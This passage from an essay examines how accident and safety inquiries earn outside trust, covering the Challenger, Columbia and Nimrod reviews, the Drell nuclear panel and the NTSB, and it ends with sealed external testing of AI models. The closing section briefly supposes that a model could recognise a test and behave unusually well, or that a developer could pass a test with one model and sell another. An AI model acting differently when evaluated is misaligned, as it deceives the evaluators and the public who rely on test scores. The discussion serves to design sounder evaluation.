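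This sequence is good evidence that the engineers changed the direction of the inquiry. It helped that the commission could hear them directly rather than through their managers. The Rogers Commission's report went well beyond the broken seal, with chapters on the accident's history, the pressures on the shuttle system and NASA's "silent safety program". McDonald and his colleague Roger Boisjoly later testified under oath in public, so viewers could compare their account with the managers'. But McDonald first spoke up unprompted, in a closed session, so neither the oath nor the public audience explains his candour.

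Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist on the commission, later said he had threatened to take his name off the main report unless the commission printed his separate analysis, which became an appendix. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, as the appendix was titled, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman also disputed one of NASA's safety arguments. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

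Readers could check Richard Feynman's reasoning about shuttle risk without trusting him. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% at the engineers' estimated rate of 1 in 100 flights, and 0.025% at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman's appendix probably did little to change the commission's findings, since the other members had already accepted that the launch decision was flawed. It had more effect on how people remember the inquiry, and Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* treats it as a dissent. It drew more readers than the same appendix by an unknown engineer would have, because Feynman was famous and had already dipped a piece of O-ring material in iced water on television to show that it lost its spring.

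### Columbia: a board that rewrote its own terms

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. NASA activated an investigation board about 90 minutes after losing contact, under a plan it had adopted after the Challenger disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003) explains that most seats went to holders of particular government posts, such as the Air Force's chief of safety. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose the chair and approved the charter.

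House Democrats wrote to President Bush that the board looked as if NASA controlled it. Their letter, published by SpaceNews, pointed out that all its initial support staff were senior NASA officials. Bart Gordon, one of the Democrats, said that the board's guidelines would not pass anybody's "smell test" of independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed*. Gehman and his colleagues were also dissatisfied, and on 18 February O'Keefe signed a new charter with these changes:

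- The board had its own technical staff and records.
- The chair controlled a separate budget and could appoint new members.
- Members could publish minority reports.
- NASA would receive the report at the same time as Congress and the public, so it could not press for changes to a finished text before anyone else had read it.

The board used this freedom. Gehman appointed three more civilian members in March, and a team of technical experts advised the board on which NASA analyses to repeat. In the first week, NASA's shuttle manager had publicly doubted that foam could have caused the accident. In July, researchers working for the board fired a block of foam at a section of wing and made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The test helped the board's credibility more than any statement about independence could have, because outsiders could see the hole for themselves.

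The right to publish minority reports also led to a ten-page supplement by Brigadier General Duane Deal, covering inspections and mechanical problems that he thought the main report had buried, played down or dropped. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Columbia investigator says report didn't go far enough*, it began as a minority opinion, although Deal said the final version was not a dissent. Publishing it let readers see where at least one member thought the others had been too gentle.

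Someone who worked on the inquiry argues instead in The Space Review that Gehman would have widened it without any pressure from Congress, because he already knew that the causes went beyond a mechanical failure. That may well be true of the inquiry's scope, but even a determined chair needs money and staff to test an agency's claims, and the first charter did not guarantee them. The inquiry was still not fully independent, because NASA administered the civilian members' pay, whereas the auditors in Gujarat were paid from a central pool.

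### The Drell panel: Congress as the client

In May 1990, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all American nuclear warheads were safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim. The House Armed Services Committee then asked Drell, Foster and Townes for an independent review. All three were insiders of a kind, since Drell and Townes had advised the government for years and Foster had run one of the laboratories. They held the security clearances needed to examine individual weapons.

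The panel wrote for Congress, which neither designed nor operated the weapons. Its public report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), disclosed that only a quarter of the stockpile contained explosives designed not to go off in a fire or crash. In other weapons, an accident could set off the ordinary explosive and scatter plutonium. The panel was particularly worried about the W88, a new submarine missile warhead that contained ordinary explosive and sat beside a rocket motor that could itself detonate. To use the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to accept a smaller blast, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight.

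Official standards allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear explosion in each accident. The panel openly warned that nobody could physically confirm such a figure for every possible accident. Being 95% confident of it from experience alone would require about three million accidents without an explosion.

Working for Congress probably affected the response to the Drell panel's findings more than it affected what the panel found. Review groups appointed by the president in 1985 and the Energy Department in 1988 had already raised many of the same concerns, and the panel complained that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. A committee that helps write the defence budget is harder to ignore than an advisory group inside the department responsible.

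By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* had judged that most of the panel's concerns were resolved, partly because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War would have led to many of those retirements anyway, and the Air Force had taken one worrying missile off its alert bombers before the panel reported. Outsiders had good reason to believe the panel about the W88 warhead, since its members had long been part of the nuclear establishment and had little to gain by criticising it. Even so, the W88 was not redesigned and remains in service with its ordinary explosive.

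### The Nimrod Review: published blame and a new regulator

A Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in flight. A military board of inquiry examined the technical causes. In December 2007 the defence secretary appointed Haddon-Cave to find out why the system for keeping the aircraft safe had failed. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that his terms of reference included assessing "where responsibility lies for any failures".

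Haddon-Cave took that literally. The Independent reported that he named ten people from the defence ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ who had contributed to the failures. BAE had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and QinetiQ was supposed to be the ministry's independent adviser on it. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved BAE's work without checking it properly. Before the crash, an outsider would have learned almost nothing about the aircraft from QinetiQ's "independent" label.

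The terms of reference clearly shaped the findings of *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), because an inquiry not told to assign responsibility would probably have named fewer people, or none. The report's harshness was also a reason to believe it, as ministries rarely choose to publish such criticism of their own senior officers. In a statement in December 2009, Haddon-Cave acknowledged that the government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations.

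But the ministry had its own reasons to accept them. It had apologised to the families and admitted responsibility before the review began. In 2008 a coroner said the Nimrod had never been airworthy, so the ministry was under heavy pressure even without the review.

Published blame can also be unfair. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, on a critical website, claims that the people named had no right of reply. It also claims that Haddon-Cave wrongly dated the start of the failings to 1998 and so praised some of those responsible. The writer says he had reported such failings himself, so he has knowledge and a personal stake. Readers of the review cannot settle this dispute without the underlying evidence.

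The Military Aviation Authority, which Haddon-Cave had recommended, started work on 1 April 2010. It sits within the ministry, which limits its independence. *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014) reports that the ministry also rejected his proposal that the new regulator take over the formal release of aircraft into service. But he had also asked for outside audits of the regulator, and the second was the *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* (MAA External Audit Panel, 2014). A temporary inquiry cannot check whether anyone follows its advice, so naming a later auditor is a useful rule to copy.

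### Does protection from blame make witnesses more candid?

The Columbia board took the opposite approach to Haddon-Cave. It chose not to assign formal blame or legal liability, and it promised witnesses confidentiality because people who have made mistakes often fear dismissal or prosecution. Witnesses did not testify under oath, and only the 13 board members and a few staff could read the signed transcripts. The board left NASA and Congress to decide separately whether anyone deserved punishment, but promised to tell them if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence.

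This secrecy was unpopular. Federal law normally requires advisory committees to meet in public, but exempts those made up entirely of federal employees. NASA put the board's five civilian members on its payroll, which made the board exempt. The board said the members needed protection from lawsuits and that public-meeting rules did not suit a full-time investigation. Secrecy News' *Shuttle Accident Board Erodes Open Meeting Law* (2003) objected that secret interviews shut out engineers and journalists who might have spotted mistakes. It added that the Challenger commission had questioned officials in public to great effect.

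The comparison with Challenger is weaker than it looks, because McDonald and Boisjoly had argued against the launch and been overruled, so they had good reason to want to be heard. Confidentiality is most useful for witnesses who fear that the truth will count against them, such as a manager who had approved the launch. Even the engineers suffered for speaking. Thiokol moved both of them away from their previous work, and McDonald regained his standing only after Rogers and members of Congress protested.

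Some of the best evidence that protecting people encourages them to report mistakes comes from Denmark. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes in confidence and without punishment. Reports rose from roughly 15 a year to around 900. The same law made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't be credited with the whole increase. Most of the reports also concerned minor incidents, so the result may not apply to witnesses of fatal accidents, who have more to lose.

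Keeping testimony confidential probably makes frightened witnesses more candid, but it gives outsiders less to check. Gehman described a partial solution in Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003). If a witness called a meeting a sham, he said, the board would look for corroboration and publish that. Confidential interviews then serve as leads, and readers do not have to take an anonymous witness's word. This method fails when the only evidence is what one person saw.

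### Permanent investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and determines their probable cause. To keep this work separate from liability, the law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Most of the evidence is not kept secret, however. Lawyers can use many of the facts investigators collect, and in major cases the board usually publishes interview transcripts, test results and other records. Outsiders can therefore check far more than they could with the Columbia board, although witnesses have less protection.

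A permanent board writes its rules before anyone knows whose mistakes it will have to examine, whereas the Columbia board had to negotiate its terms with NASA while debris was still lying in Texas. A permanent board also builds a record. The NTSB investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, most of which never become national news, so outsiders can judge it on ordinary work as well as on famous disasters. It can also check, years later, what happened to its recommendations.

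The independence of the National Transportation Safety Board has limits. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts because they understand the equipment, although the board excludes them from its final analysis. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allows the president to remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Even so, board members have more formal protection than members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had.

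Temporary inquiries are better suited than permanent boards to unusual questions. An accident board would have had no reason to examine the W88 in 1990, since the warhead had not had an accident. A government can also recruit someone like Feynman, who would serve for a few months but never take a permanent post. A reasonable compromise is a permanent body that has its own staff, budget and legal powers and adds outside members for particular cases. NASA's 2003 plan had the standing membership but left the budget and staff under NASA's control.

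### When the evidence must stay secret

Some evidence could help an enemy build a weapon or a criminal attack a computer network, so reviewers can't simply publish it. There are several other ways to give outsiders some assurance.

| Method | What it can prove | Whom the public must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified annex for legislators | People outside the executive have read the evidence behind the public report | The legislators and their staff |
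| Security-cleared critic on the panel | Somebody inclined to object has seen the evidence | The critic, and the officials who granted access |
| Separate teams with the same evidence | The conclusion does not depend on one team's mistakes or interests | Whoever supplied the evidence |
| Sealed testing of an AI model | A particular model got a particular score on hidden questions | The makers of the equipment, and the authors of the questions |

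**Classified annexes.** The Drell panel put its assessment of individual weapons in a secret section that the committee could read. This works only if legislators understand the material and are free to say when the public version misrepresents it. Congress's access to the Columbia interviews was tightly restricted. Spear, Shaw and Leusner (2003) reported that a handful of members and up to 16 staff could read about 225 interviews and take notes, but could not copy them or publish names or specific details.

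A government could also publish a cryptographic hash of a secret annex. The hash is a short code computed from the annex's text, and changing even one word would produce a different code. When the annex became public, historians could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Until then, readers would still need a redaction statement, because they could not tell from the hash whether the missing pages matter.

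**Security-cleared critics.** Approval is more convincing from someone who would readily have refused it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a weapon is unsafe. If a loyal insider would object to one in ten unsafe weapons and no safe ones, the insider's approval lowers that chance to 18.4%. Approval from a critic who would object to eight in ten unsafe weapons and no safe ones lowers it to 4.8%. If the critic would also object to half of all safe weapons, approval still lowers it from 20% to 9.1%.

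The government usually decides who gets a security clearance, though, and it can take one away. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. A critic would be more convincing if an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, nominated them and the government had to tell legislators why it rejected any nominee.

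The Drell panel wanted separate "Red Teams" to challenge every nuclear weapon design. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could serve on its Red Team, and each of the two laboratories that designed warheads would lead the review of the other's work. A team that could not settle a safety dispute could take it as far as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

Congress also got a second opinion on the whole stockpile from Ray Kidder, a physicist at one of those laboratories, who answered questions from another House committee. His *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called the safety record "remarkably good" and noted that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. This doesn't contradict the Drell panel's worries, since a weapon with a clean record can still be vulnerable in a fire. The two reports gave outsiders a better picture than either would have alone.

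More teams can't make up for missing evidence. In the earlier probability model, a team has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of three steps: seeing, recognising and reporting a problem. If one team clears the system, the risk that it is unsafe falls from 20% to 10.9%. If a second team works independently from the same files and also clears it, the risk falls to about 7.1%. Even an unlimited number of teams could not get it below 4.8%, because in a fifth of unsafe cases the decisive file never reaches any of them. A second team should therefore be able to request files that the first did not see.

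**Sealed testing.** Secrecy is harder to manage when both the AI developer and the evaluator need it. The developer wants to protect its model, while the evaluator wants to hide the test questions so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons could also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. They find that existing methods rarely protect the evaluator. For example, when the organisers of a well-known reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 model, they used only a "semi-private" set of questions, partly because the questions had to pass through OpenAI's systems.

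One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The test would work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score. Both can inspect it.
2. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
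4. The program runs the test, publishes the score with a hash of the model, and deletes everything else.

Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips. Secure multiparty computation relies on mathematics instead. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking parts, so that 7 might become 52 and −45, and gives the parts to different computers. The computers can calculate with the parts without access to the original numbers, as long as they do not pool the parts. This method is still far too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

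Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could also pass a test with a cautious version of a model and then sell a different one. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. A hash could serve as the identifier, but customers can't compute the hash of a model they never receive. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show them that an answer came from the model with the published hash without revealing the model. But such proofs are very slow for large models, so regulators would probably have to inspect the developer's servers instead.

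Perfect secrecy on both sides would not make the test a good one. Nobody outside could tell whether the hidden questions covered the right dangers, or whether the model had recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. If this nonprofit could read the questions in confidence, it could report publicly on whether they were good. The public would then rely on its judgement of the test, and the hardware would verify only the score.
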